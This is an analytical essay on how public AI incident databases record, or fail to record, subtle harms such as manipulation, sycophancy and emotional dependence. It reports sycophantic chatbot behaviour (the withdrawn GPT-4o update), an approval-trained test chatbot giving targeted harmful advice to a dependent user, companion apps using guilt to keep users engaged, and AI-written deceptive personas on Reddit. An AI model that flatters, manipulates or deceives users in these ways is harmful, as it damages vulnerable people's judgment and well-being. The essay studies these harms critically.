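# What public AI incident records can and cannot reveal about subtle behavioral harms

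## What public AI incident records are and how they are compiled

Public AI incident records are databases and press archives of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. Typical entries concern a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to extort money from a parent, or a court filing with invented citations. The idea comes from older safety fields. Aviation regulators keep accident files, and computer security has the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a shared catalog of software flaws. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) names that program as an inspiration for the AI Incident Database, which exists to make similar failures less likely in the future.

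Researchers and governments also use the records as evidence of which AI harms are common or growing, so it matters which kinds of harm can enter them. A crash leaves a wreck, a date and a police file, but subtle behavioral harms tend to be gradual, private or unnoticed. These harms come from how a system treats or influences the people who use it. Examples are manipulation (influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning), sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and emotional dependence on a chatbot that displaces other support. How well the records can measure such harms depends first on how entries are created.

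### The four main databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in late 2020. Anyone may submit a news article, court filing or other document through a web form, and human editors decide how to handle each submission. The AIID's *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor.

The submission form is open, but contributions are uneven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people and the rest were anonymous. The database's own leaderboard credits Atherton, an editor, with 3,336, more than half of the total. Atherton acknowledges that one editor's research therefore shapes the collection. In *AI Incident Roundup*, which covers the 148 incident numbers added between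 May and July 2026, Atherton (2026) explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local coverage, and warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

Mengesha and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By late September, the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697. The total is probably a little lower than that, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

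The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, the project entered its first phase in 2023. It does not currently accept submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes articles from Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and screens them with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The published procedure does not mention a human editor, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

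Automation makes AIM much larger. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it in mid-2026. At the start of December the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave a combined total of about 19,533, against about 18,935 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page three weeks earlier. That is close to 30 new entries a day. (The methodology page gives two averages for daily intake, around 10 and around 30; the front-page totals fit the higher one.)

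The third collection, AIAAIC, stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It describes itself as an independent, open, public-interest initiative, and the AI Incident Database's *Related Work* page credits it to Charlie Pownall. Members of the public submit cases through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the repository's user guide. The form invites cases of demonstrable harm and cases in which a system's opacity contributed to a backlash, so a controversy can qualify where the AIID would require a harmful event. AIAAIC's size is known only roughly. A post on the research blog beSpacific, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, quotes the repository's own older figure of "1,000+" entries. Researchers also use the repository; for example, *Who is Responsible When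 AI Fails?* (2025) used its entries to build a taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies reports from the AIID and does not collect its own. A language-model pipeline built and operated by Arcola AI sorts each incident by type and severity of harm, using thirteen categories that include psychological and epistemic harm. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page, the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though some misclassifications probably remain. Because the AIID is its only source, the tracker has the same gaps and cannot cover more incidents, and a finding that appears in both has not been independently confirmed.

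### Reports, incidents, issues, hazards and variants

The AIID distinguishes reports from incidents. A *report* is a source document, such as an article or a legal complaint. An *incident* is the event itself. Editors summarize each incident in its own record and may attach many reports to it. The current rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part and which allegedly harmed, or came close to harming, people, property or the environment. The definition deliberately covers alleged harm, because the editors do not rule on whether the claim is true.

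The other two terms date from 2022, when a backlog of submissions had built up that described risks but no harmful event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition of an incident "eventy". It excluded, for instance, an article on the risks that deepfakes pose to online relationships, because the article gave no specific example. For such material they introduced the *issue*, an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They also introduced the *variant*, a distinct incident that involves the same system as one already in the database and has similar causes and harms. Variants were meant to deal with scale, since a chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in nearly the same way.

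AIM records both incidents and hazards. The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm. Paeth and colleagues treat "issue" and "hazard" as analogous and plan to harmonize them, but the AIID's definition of an issue includes harm that has already happened undetected, while the OECD's definition of a hazard covers only possible future harm. This difference is large for manipulation and dependence, which can go unnoticed even by the person affected.

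Applied as written, the two sets of rules sort the same material differently:

| Material | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| A specific event with alleged harm | Incident | Incident |
| A near miss that an outside intervention stopped | Incident | Hazard |
| A demonstrated weakness that nobody has exploited | Issue | Hazard |
| A forecast of future damage | Normally excluded as an incident | Hazard, if the damage is plausible |
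| A new article on an old event | Another report under the same incident | Probably a separate entry after four days |

The row on forecasts matters in practice. On December 1, 2026, for example, AIM's hazards included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could make global asset prices collapse.

### One lawsuit, two routes

On the same day, AIM listed a federal lawsuit against Google by parents from eight US states. The parents allege that the company's Gemini tools, built into educational products, harm pupils' education and well-being, partly by eroding critical thinking. If they are right, the harm is subtle, because it is spread over many classrooms and has no obvious date.

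In AIM's published procedure, a story starts as a cluster of articles that Event Registry has grouped as one event and tagged with AI concepts. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, screens the clusters by their summaries and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the rest. The models then label each article separately based on its text, and the cluster takes the most common label. A cluster first labeled an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and tags from three articles by highly ranked outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and o3-mini determines whether the new story belongs with any of them.

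The Gemini suit was classified as an incident, with "Other" as its type of harm. The machine-written justification refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". In effect, a claim in a complaint was enough for the case to be counted as actual harm.

AIM then gathers further coverage for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of reporting and warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Lawsuits make news for years, so if the Gemini case led to a ruling in 2027 and a settlement in 2028, each could become a new AIM incident.

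The AIID starts a record only after somebody submits an article or the complaint itself. The submitter enters the text and dates, marks the document as describing an incident or an issue, and either gives an existing incident number or leaves the field blank. An editor then checks, among other things, that there is a specific event in which an AI system helped to produce harm or near harm. The Gemini suit could be classified as an incident or an issue. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a class action may reveal an ongoing incident if it describes a bounded deployment and traceable decisions, and that a source describing only aggregate risk should be classified as an issue. If the complaint describes what happened to a particular pupil at a particular school, it would probably yield an incident, dated to the earliest documented harm rather than the day of filing. Later rulings would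 be added as further reports under the same number. A complaint arguing only that Gemini weakens pupils' thinking in general would probably yield an issue.

A single lawsuit could therefore produce several incidents in AIM and one issue, or nothing, in the AIID. AIM also handles a story within days, while the AIID can take much longer. On August 14, 2026, an Australian broadcaster reported that an AI note-taker had put a false claim of drug use into a patient's medical record. The AIID added the story as Incident 1695 five weeks later. In the same week, its editors entered a Kansas police case that local television had covered in 2022.

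Mengesha and colleagues encountered these differences when they searched both databases for US cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AIID and 77 in AIM. Many of the 77 were duplicates or composite narratives, meaning articles about a pattern or many cases at once. With those removed, AIM had three individual cases, fewer than the six among the AIID's 12 entries. The comparison might differ for other questions or search filters.

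### Records outside the databases

Much of what is publicly known about subtle harms is in documents that the databases index, summarize or miss. Press investigations are the most familiar of these. Between 2024 and 2026, reporters described the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, sometimes over thousands of messages. Wrongful-death lawsuits followed. A legal complaint can be far more detailed than a news story, but it is one party's account, and the case may settle before a court rules on the claims. Atherton and McGregor therefore instruct editors to keep describing the conduct as alleged after a settlement without an admission.

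Regulators' files include recall notices, investigation reports and the crash reports that makers of automated vehicles must submit. These are strong sources where they exist, but there are few comparable records for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues found no public source with complete data on the self-harm conversations they were studying.

Company disclosures fill a small part of that gap. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users have conversations that suggest suicidal planning. The estimate describes a population rather than a particular event, but the AIID's human editors made an exception and gave it an entry. Mengesha and colleagues classed that entry as a composite narrative.

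Atherton and McGregor ask editors to base a new incident on a primary document if possible (a court filing, a regulator's notice, a company's own statement), then on independent journalism with clear sourcing, then on specialist or local outlets, and on a first-hand social media post only if nothing else exists. They caution that an institution's document is good evidence of what the institution did but may be self-protective about who was responsible. AIM uses only news, so it covers court filings only through press reports. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

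### The argument against counting subtle harms this way

These intake procedures give rise to an argument with four premises:

1. The records are built to admit events. A harm that accumulates over months, with no episode that anyone could date, enters as an issue or hazard, inside a composite narrative, or not at all.
2. Salient events enter more easily than quiet ones, because a journalist has to find the story worth telling and, for the AIID, a contributor has to notice it.
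3. Causes are hard to assign. Even when a person's decline is plain to see, it may be impossible to show that a chatbot contributed to it.
4. Categories shift, both in their definitions and in the way people and models apply them, so counts can move while the world stays the same.

Public incident records are weak evidence about how common subtle behavioral harms are, but one well-documented case can still show that a kind of harm occurs.

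The first three premises suggest that the records miss most subtle harms, but that alone would not prevent analysts from using them to track change over time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods by the same method, so a database that recorded one in a hundred cases every year could still show a rise. The fourth premise matters because it implies that the biases are not stable.

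The people who keep the records accept much of this. The OECD's front page describes AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor", and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyzes AIM's contents as shifts in coverage. Atherton and McGregor write that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents. Mengesha and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That is plausible for crashes and frauds, but for a harm that seldom produces an event, the lower bound could be near zero whatever the true figure is.

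## What a subtle behavioral harm is, and whether it counts as an incident

A database of events can include more or fewer cases of manipulation, sycophancy and emotional dependence depending on what those terms mean and how strictly its editors define an event.

### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

Suppose a man tells a companion app (a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner) that he wants to cancel his subscription. If the app describes a useful feature he has never tried, it tries to persuade him, because it gives him a reason he can weigh. If it falsely claims that he will have to pay a cancellation fee, it deceives him. If it threatens to send his private chats to his employer, it coerces him, because the threat leaves him no acceptable way to refuse, even if he understands the situation. The app might instead beg him not to abandon it. This plea contains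 no threat and perhaps no claim that he could check and find false. It works by arousing the guilt he would feel about deserting a person, although the app is probably not one.

Most philosophers would call the plea manipulation, but they disagree about why. Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argued that a manipulator tries to push someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. Guilt toward a program would be an example, since the emotion does not fit the situation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, emphasized hidden influence, in which the target does not understand how someone else is steering the decision. Michael Klenk (2022) disagreed in *(Online) Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation can be open and that its distinguishing feature is carelessness about reasons. The manipulator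 chooses a method because it works, whether or not it helps the other person see the reasons for or against a choice.

Noggle's account is difficult to apply to chatbots because it depends on intention, which is hard to establish for software. The hidden-influence account has trouble with begging, which the user can see, unless the hidden part is the company's commercial reason for it. Klenk's account fits more easily because a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking rewards whatever has that effect, whether or not it gives them good reasons to continue. For incident records, the most practical test is whether the influence bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, regardless of intention.

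European law uses a narrower concept. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain practices outright. The first ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

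The begging app might escape the first ban if the man merely stays for ten more minutes, since that is hardly significant harm. The word "purposefully" also fits a company that scripts guilt-laden farewells better than a model that picked up flattery in training. In one respect, though, Article 5 reaches further than an incident database. Because likely harm is enough, a company could break the law before its product had hurt anyone. (The Act defines a "serious incident" separately, for its reporting rules.)

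### Sycophancy, emotional dependence and distorted belief

Sycophancy is flattery or agreement at the user's expense. Praising a good essay is not sycophantic in itself, but if the model would have praised the essay whatever its quality, the writer learns nothing from the praise. Unlike a manipulative system, which steers the user toward some outcome, a sycophantic one follows the user's existing views and makes them seem better founded than they are. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable", and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That promise assumes that what pleases people in the moment can differ from what they are glad of later.

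Emotional dependence on a chatbot is heavy use for comfort or company that is also hard to reduce and displaces other support. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening but still sees friends as much as before does not meet this definition. According to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), an OpenAI and MIT study of nearly 1,000 people found that heavier daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people. This correlation cannot show whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

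Distorted belief is a belief, or a degree of confidence, that has drifted away from the evidence over repeated exchanges. For example, a chatbot might agree for three months that a user has overturned modern physics, with each session making the next correction harder to accept. This differs from a single error such as a wrong train time, which the traveler discovers at the station. *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, AIM, covers research into this pattern and uses the term "delusion spiral" for it. Researchers who work with developers' usage data look for a related property of conversations, called "disempowerment potential".

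Sycophancy and manipulation are behaviors of an AI system, and they may or may not leave a user dependent or with distorted beliefs. A transcript can be good evidence that a system flattered a user without showing whether the user believed the flattery, acted on it or dismissed it. Incident databases record harm, so their editors also need evidence that the flattery harmed the user.

### What makes these harms subtle

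Subtle behavioral harms accumulate over many conversations, even if no single conversation looks harmful. Hannah Rose Kirk, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that people who interact with a system repeatedly are "also changing based on those interactions". A friend who read one night's chat with a chatbot might find only sympathy and encouragement, and would have to read months of conversations to notice that the user had stopped mentioning other people.

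The person affected may also be a poor witness. Someone whose beliefs have drifted judges the chatbot's answers by those same beliefs, so the answers seem sensible. Others notice the flattery and like it. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a small group of users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its general release seemed to like it. Asking users whether they are satisfied is a reasonable way to find a broken feature, but it can make flattery look like an improvement.

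Sometimes the harm falls on a small minority of users and the others can't see it. Micah Carroll, of the University of California at Berkeley, and colleagues trained chatbots to win users' approval and then tested them on fictional people. One chatbot, playing a therapist, told a recovering addict named Pedro to take "a small hit of meth" to get through the week. It gave this advice only when its stored notes indicated that Pedro depended on its guidance. Carroll told The Washington Post that most users of such a system would see only reasonable answers, and that only the company could detect the harmful ones. The experiment shows that training for approval can produce targeted bad advice, but it doesn't show that a real patient has received such advice.

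In other cases the harm is spread over very many people. Each may become slightly overconfident, or slightly less likely to call a friend. Hardly any would have a story worth telling a journalist, even if the total effect were large.

### The AI Incident Database's inclusion test

The AIID has the most explicit rules for such cases. In Version 2 of their guide, published in October 2026, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask of a proposed incident:

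1. **Is there a specific event?** The source must describe a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of them. A trend or a general criticism is too little.
2. **Is there an identifiable AI system?** The exact model may be unknown, but the source must establish that AI was involved.
3. **Did the system help to cause the harm?** Editors ask whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it.
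4. **Was there harm, or a credible near miss?** Someone or something must have suffered a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience. Psychological harm counts.
5. **Is the evidence adequate?** At least one source must support the essential facts, and editors must be able to express any doubt without writing speculation.

None of the five questions excludes manipulation or dependence as a type of harm. Most exclusions come from the guide's further rules about evidence. Editors should normally leave out "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events" unless the claims describe a bounded episode. They should file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases, and a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the underlying incidents. A false or offensive chatbot reply is also not enough without something more, such as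 a user's reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. Atherton and McGregor describe all these rules as defaults from which editors may depart.

When harm is spread thinly, no amount of statistical evidence can settle the causal question for each individual case. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a risky investment. If the chatbot answered soberly, 20,000 of them would invest and regret it. Because it flatters them, 30,000 do. Assuming the flattery put nobody off, it caused 10,000 bad decisions. But if nothing distinguishes those 10,000 people from the other 20,000, there is only a one in three chance that flattery changed any given investor's decision. An editor who asks whether each loss would probably have happened anyway has to answer yes every time, so the database records no incident. Conversation logs might identify some of the 10,000, such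 as people who were about to back out until the chatbot encouraged them, but outsiders seldom have the logs.

Three real cases show how the test works in practice: OpenAI's sycophantic update, an undisclosed experiment in persuasion on the discussion site Reddit, and a study of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Applied strictly, the questions give these answers:

| Question | GPT-4o update | Reddit experiment | Companion-app farewells |
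|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event | Yes, a release and withdrawal within days | Yes, about four months of comments in one forum | No, a pattern with no individual case identified |
| Identifiable system | Yes | Yes, although the model is unnamed | Yes, six apps |
| Causal role | Clear for the flattery, unclear for later harm | Clear | Clear for the messages, less so for harm to users |
| Harm or near harm | Possible, but not shown by the update alone | Alleged deception and emotional manipulation | Longer conversations; further harm not shown |
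| Adequate evidence | Strong on the update, weak on its victims | Strong on the conduct, weak on its effects | Good on the pattern, absent on individuals |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see the model was misbehaving, and they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

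OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training. This made the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies users had approved of, and users sometimes prefer agreeable ones. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its favorable test results.

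The update is unusually well documented as an event, with exact dates, a named model and an admission from the developer, but whether it caused harm is in doubt. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behavior can raise concerns about mental health and over-reliance. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the model reassured users even when they said they had stopped taking their medication. That is alarming, but a screenshot of such a reply doesn't show whether the user had really stopped, was only testing the model, or later became ill, which an editor applying the AIID's rule on chatbot replies would want to know.

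The AIID seems to have handled the update accordingly. Its entity page for the model, *GPT-4o*, shows only some of the related incidents, and none of those shown is about the update. The database includes the *Washington Post* article that discusses the withdrawal, but the article's page doesn't link it to any incident, which suggests that an editor filed the article as an issue.

Sycophancy appears among the GPT-4o incidents when a visible event followed. One entry alleges that ChatGPT backed a Danish tenant's false business claims and advised him to withhold rent before his eviction. Others concern a suicide attempt by a man whose delusions the model had allegedly reinforced, and a Florida pastor whom it allegedly discouraged from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism. Each entry's title names the eviction, suicide attempt or embolism. If the same conversations had led only to a year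 of misplaced confidence, they would probably not have become entries.

Analysts also cannot assume that such cases resulted from the update. The AI Incident Database dates its incident on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT gave him guidance on suicide, to April 11, 2025, nearly two weeks before the release. Another entry covers several users whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced between March and June, a period that extends well before and after the four days of the update.

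AIM was less hesitant to file the material. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) dates from seven months after the withdrawal. Its machine-written summary mentions reports and lawsuits that "allege" harm, but the justification beneath it states as fact that a ChatGPT update led to mental health crises, hospitalizations and three deaths. The update it refers to is probably the spring 2025 changes. The two databases also differ in what they describe. The AIID's entries describe individuals whom chatbots allegedly harmed, while AIM's entry attributes a group of crises to a product change.

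### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and others try to change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there without telling anyone (Simon Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, but some were still written in the voice of invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*).

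The researchers measured the effect of their 1,783 comments by counting the "deltas" they earned, which the forum's users award to comments that change their minds, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A delta is good evidence that a comment had an effect but much poorer evidence of manipulation, because a comment might combine a sound argument with a false claim to have lived through an assault, and the delta does not show which of these influenced the reader. Any influence the argument had was persuasion, but if the reader gave way out of deference to a survivor who did not exist, the comment succeeded through deception, and perhaps through manipulation as well.

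The AIID recorded the experiment as *Incident 1043*, with six reports attached. The entry names the forum's users as the harmed party and mentions alleged emotional manipulation, unauthorized demographic profiling and breaches of the forum's rules. It does not identify any user who was worse off as a result, so the evidence of harm is no better than for the GPT-4o update, which reached far more people. The editors appear to have treated the deceit itself as a wrong to everyone in the forum. That reading is defensible, and Version 2 of the guide, which is newer than the entry, supports it by allowing a bounded campaign of deceptive content to qualify if it is tied to "epistemic" harm, meaning damage to people's ability to know what is true.

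On the same reading, an editor could also have admitted the GPT-4o update, as a bounded release that misled users about the quality of their own ideas. The two cases differ mostly in that the Zurich researchers planned what they did, chose a target and kept it secret. A machine classifier that applies MIT's risk categories placed the Zurich entry under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and labeled it as deliberate and caused mainly by a human. Manipulation of this kind resembles an ordinary offense committed with a new tool, whereas flattery that emerges from training has no comparable culprit and is harder to recognize as something that somebody did.

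The database dates Incident 1043 to April 26, 2025, the day the moderators told their community about the experiment, although the researchers had stopped posting comments weeks earlier. If the moderators had never found out, people who awarded deltas to invented survivors would still believe they had been talking to real ones, and the database would have no incident to record.

The response to the experiment made it still more visible. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit considered legal action and that the university said it would not publish the results. Withholding the results may be ethically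 right, but it means that the public has a thorough account of the researchers' conduct and no published analysis of how much the experiment changed anyone's beliefs.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, and identified six tactics for prolonging the conversation. Some replies appealed to guilt, some hinted that the user would miss something, and others ignored the goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave, I need you!" Tangermann reports in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* that five of the six apps studied used emotionally loaded statements of this kind.

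Published figures differ on how often they did so. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported at least one tactic in more than 37% of farewells, while Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged* reported 43% of 1,200. Either way, the practice was common in the apps studied. It could also be effective, since the Gazette reports that users' activity after saying goodbye increased by up to 14 times. That is a maximum, however, and if users otherwise did very little after saying goodbye, the increase may still have produced only a short chat.

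Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of manipulation in the philosophical sense, because the messages exploit feelings that make sense between people to keep someone in an app. It also most plainly fails the AIID's test. The study covers many separate exchanges, each of which happened at a particular time, but it reports them as percentages, so readers cannot identify any particular person who was affected. If the researchers' own test accounts said some of the goodbyes, those conversations involved no real user. The harm is also uncertain. Annoyance or twenty lost minutes would count as ordinary inconvenience, and the figures do not show whether repeated pleas lead to dependence. Under the guide, the study therefore counts as an issue, and would remain one until someone reported a traceable case.

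It is unclear whether either database has an entry for the farewell study, but AIM can classify similar research differently from the AIID. In August 2026, AIM added OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), which is based on work at Stanford University. According to the summary, intensive use of companions "can worsen" loneliness, especially among people with few friends offline. The justification goes further and says that such use "has directly led to psychological harm", which is AIM's criterion for an incident. AIM therefore counts this aggregate study as harm that has already happened, while the AIID would file it as an issue.

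AIM does separate warnings from findings. Three months earlier, OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* (2026) covered warnings that chatbots could use private data to tailor persuasive messages. According to its summary, the articles reported no concrete incidents, and the harms were plausible future ones, which fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. But AIM does not separate a finding about a population from an event in one person's life, so the farewell study would probably count as an incident there if its press coverage used the language of harm.

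### The case for requiring an event

The AIID has good practical reasons for its rule. An editor can check whether a court received a complaint, whether a tenant lost his home, and whether an article and a lawsuit concern the same death. If later reporting undermines the story, the editor can correct or remove the entry. A company that disputes a claim about a particular conversation can produce the conversation.

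Aggregate claims are much harder to correct and count. Before correcting an entry on the farewell study, for example, an editor would have to establish which version of the analysis each of the two percentages came from. If three more teams studied the same apps, their samples might overlap, and nobody could say whether the database contained one harm, four harms or several million. Unclear boundaries between incidents can inflate a count. Most of AIM's self-harm entries for 2025 disappeared once Mengesha and colleagues had removed duplicates and composite narratives.

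Critics can reply that the rule sorts material by its form, when it should consider how serious the harm is and how good the evidence is. Under the rule, one local news story about a man who lost his home after following a chatbot's advice can become an incident, but a careful experiment with thousands of participants can't if it shows only that flattery makes people worse at judging their own plans. The experiment might be far stronger evidence of a far larger harm. Requiring an event therefore limits what the database can show, regardless of how common a harm is.

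The reliance on allegations is a more basic problem than the wording of the guide. When the AIID introduced issues as a category in 2022, McGregor and colleagues explained that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that the material meets the stricter criteria for an incident. This works well when a car hits a pedestrian. But someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery or has not noticed a change in their own beliefs has no complaint to make. The allegation then usually has to come from a relative, a lawyer or a researcher, and relatives and lawyers often step in only after a crisis.

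Defenders of the rule have a good answer to part of this. A factory's accident book is useful even though it omits slow lung disease, which the factory needs health checks to find. Atherton and McGregor present the AIID as a map of documented events and warn against treating it as a census. Requiring an event makes sense for that purpose, and a looser rule would damage the entries that now work well. But readers have to keep that purpose in mind. Someone who searches the incidents for companion apps that use guilt on their users and finds few may conclude that the practice is rare, when the low count mainly reflects the filing rule.

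### Whether the "issue" category repairs this

A study filed as an issue stays in the AIID, where users can search issues together with incidents, so a researcher interested in manipulative farewells could still find the evidence. The definition of an issue includes undetected harm, so it also covers a chatbot that has been distorting people's beliefs unnoticed.

But editors do much less work on an issue than on an incident, because "issue" is essentially a label for a single source document. Ten articles about the farewell study could therefore appear in the database as ten issue reports, with no shared record linking them to one finding. Analyses built on the AIID's incidents, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, leave issues out, and MIT acknowledges that its severity scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. MIT gives the example of worker displacement, but misplaced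 confidence spread over millions of users is also this kind of harm.

The category also mixes different kinds of evidence. McGregor and colleagues introduced it with examples that included an AI "prosecutor" in China, which had not yet harmed anyone, and street signs altered in ways that could fool a machine-learning system. A measured pattern of guilt-laden messages in apps with millions of users now belongs in it too. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell a practice researchers have observed from a risk someone has imagined.

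More fundamentally, the definition overlooks harms that researchers can detect in a population but not in any individual member. The 10,000 bad investments in the earlier example have already occurred, and a good study would find them, so they are neither yet to occur nor undetected. The guide says to treat a statistical finding as an issue until someone resolves the underlying incidents. This assumes that someone eventually can. For some subtle harms, no one ever will be able to, because the information needed to identify the affected individuals does not exist.

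The AI Incident Database's editors avoided part of this problem when they made an exception for OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users. *Incident 1253* cites the company's estimates that hundreds of thousands of people a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also cites press reports of users who were hospitalized, divorced or died, which tie the entry to some specific events. The estimates don't show how many of the hundreds of thousands were already unwell before they used ChatGPT, or how many it helped. The entry makes a large possible harm more visible than an issue report would have, but it is still a single entry in the database, as is the Danish tenant's eviction.

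## Selection: which harms reach the public record

Someone has to notice a harm, connect it with an AI system and make it public before an editor can apply any inclusion rule. Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel with six filters, all of which a harm must pass to become an entry: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

### The six filters

Detection means that a harm occurs and somebody could notice it. A fatal robotaxi crash leaves a body, a damaged car and usually witnesses. Dependence on a chatbot grows without any such event. A woman whose use of a companion app rises from ten minutes a day in January to three hours a day in June may never notice a change from one day to the next, and she may consider the app a good part of her life.

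Attribution, in this scheme, means only that somebody recognizes AI's part in the harm, not that they prove it. A robotaxi crash is easy to attribute because the car has no driver and usually has its operator's name on the door. If the woman stops seeing her friends, her family can put it down to work, depression or a breakup, and they may not know that the app exists. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the system goes out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

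To be recorded, a harm has to leave evidence that survives. When a car crashes, police, hospitals and the car's sensors all document it. Chatbot conversations also leave a record, often a complete one, but it is stored in the user's account and on the company's servers, and the user can delete their own copy. Even a complete transcript doesn't record effects outside the conversation, such as the user skipping dinners with friends.

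Most private harms probably stay out of the public record because nobody discloses them. Makers of automated vehicles have to report crashes, but a lonely person has good reasons to keep quiet, a therapist has a duty of confidentiality, and a company seldom gains by publishing its users' troubles. Some people do speak up, such as the ChatGPT users who describe their own delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. But people who are still deluded would not describe their beliefs as delusions, so those who speak up tend to have recovered.

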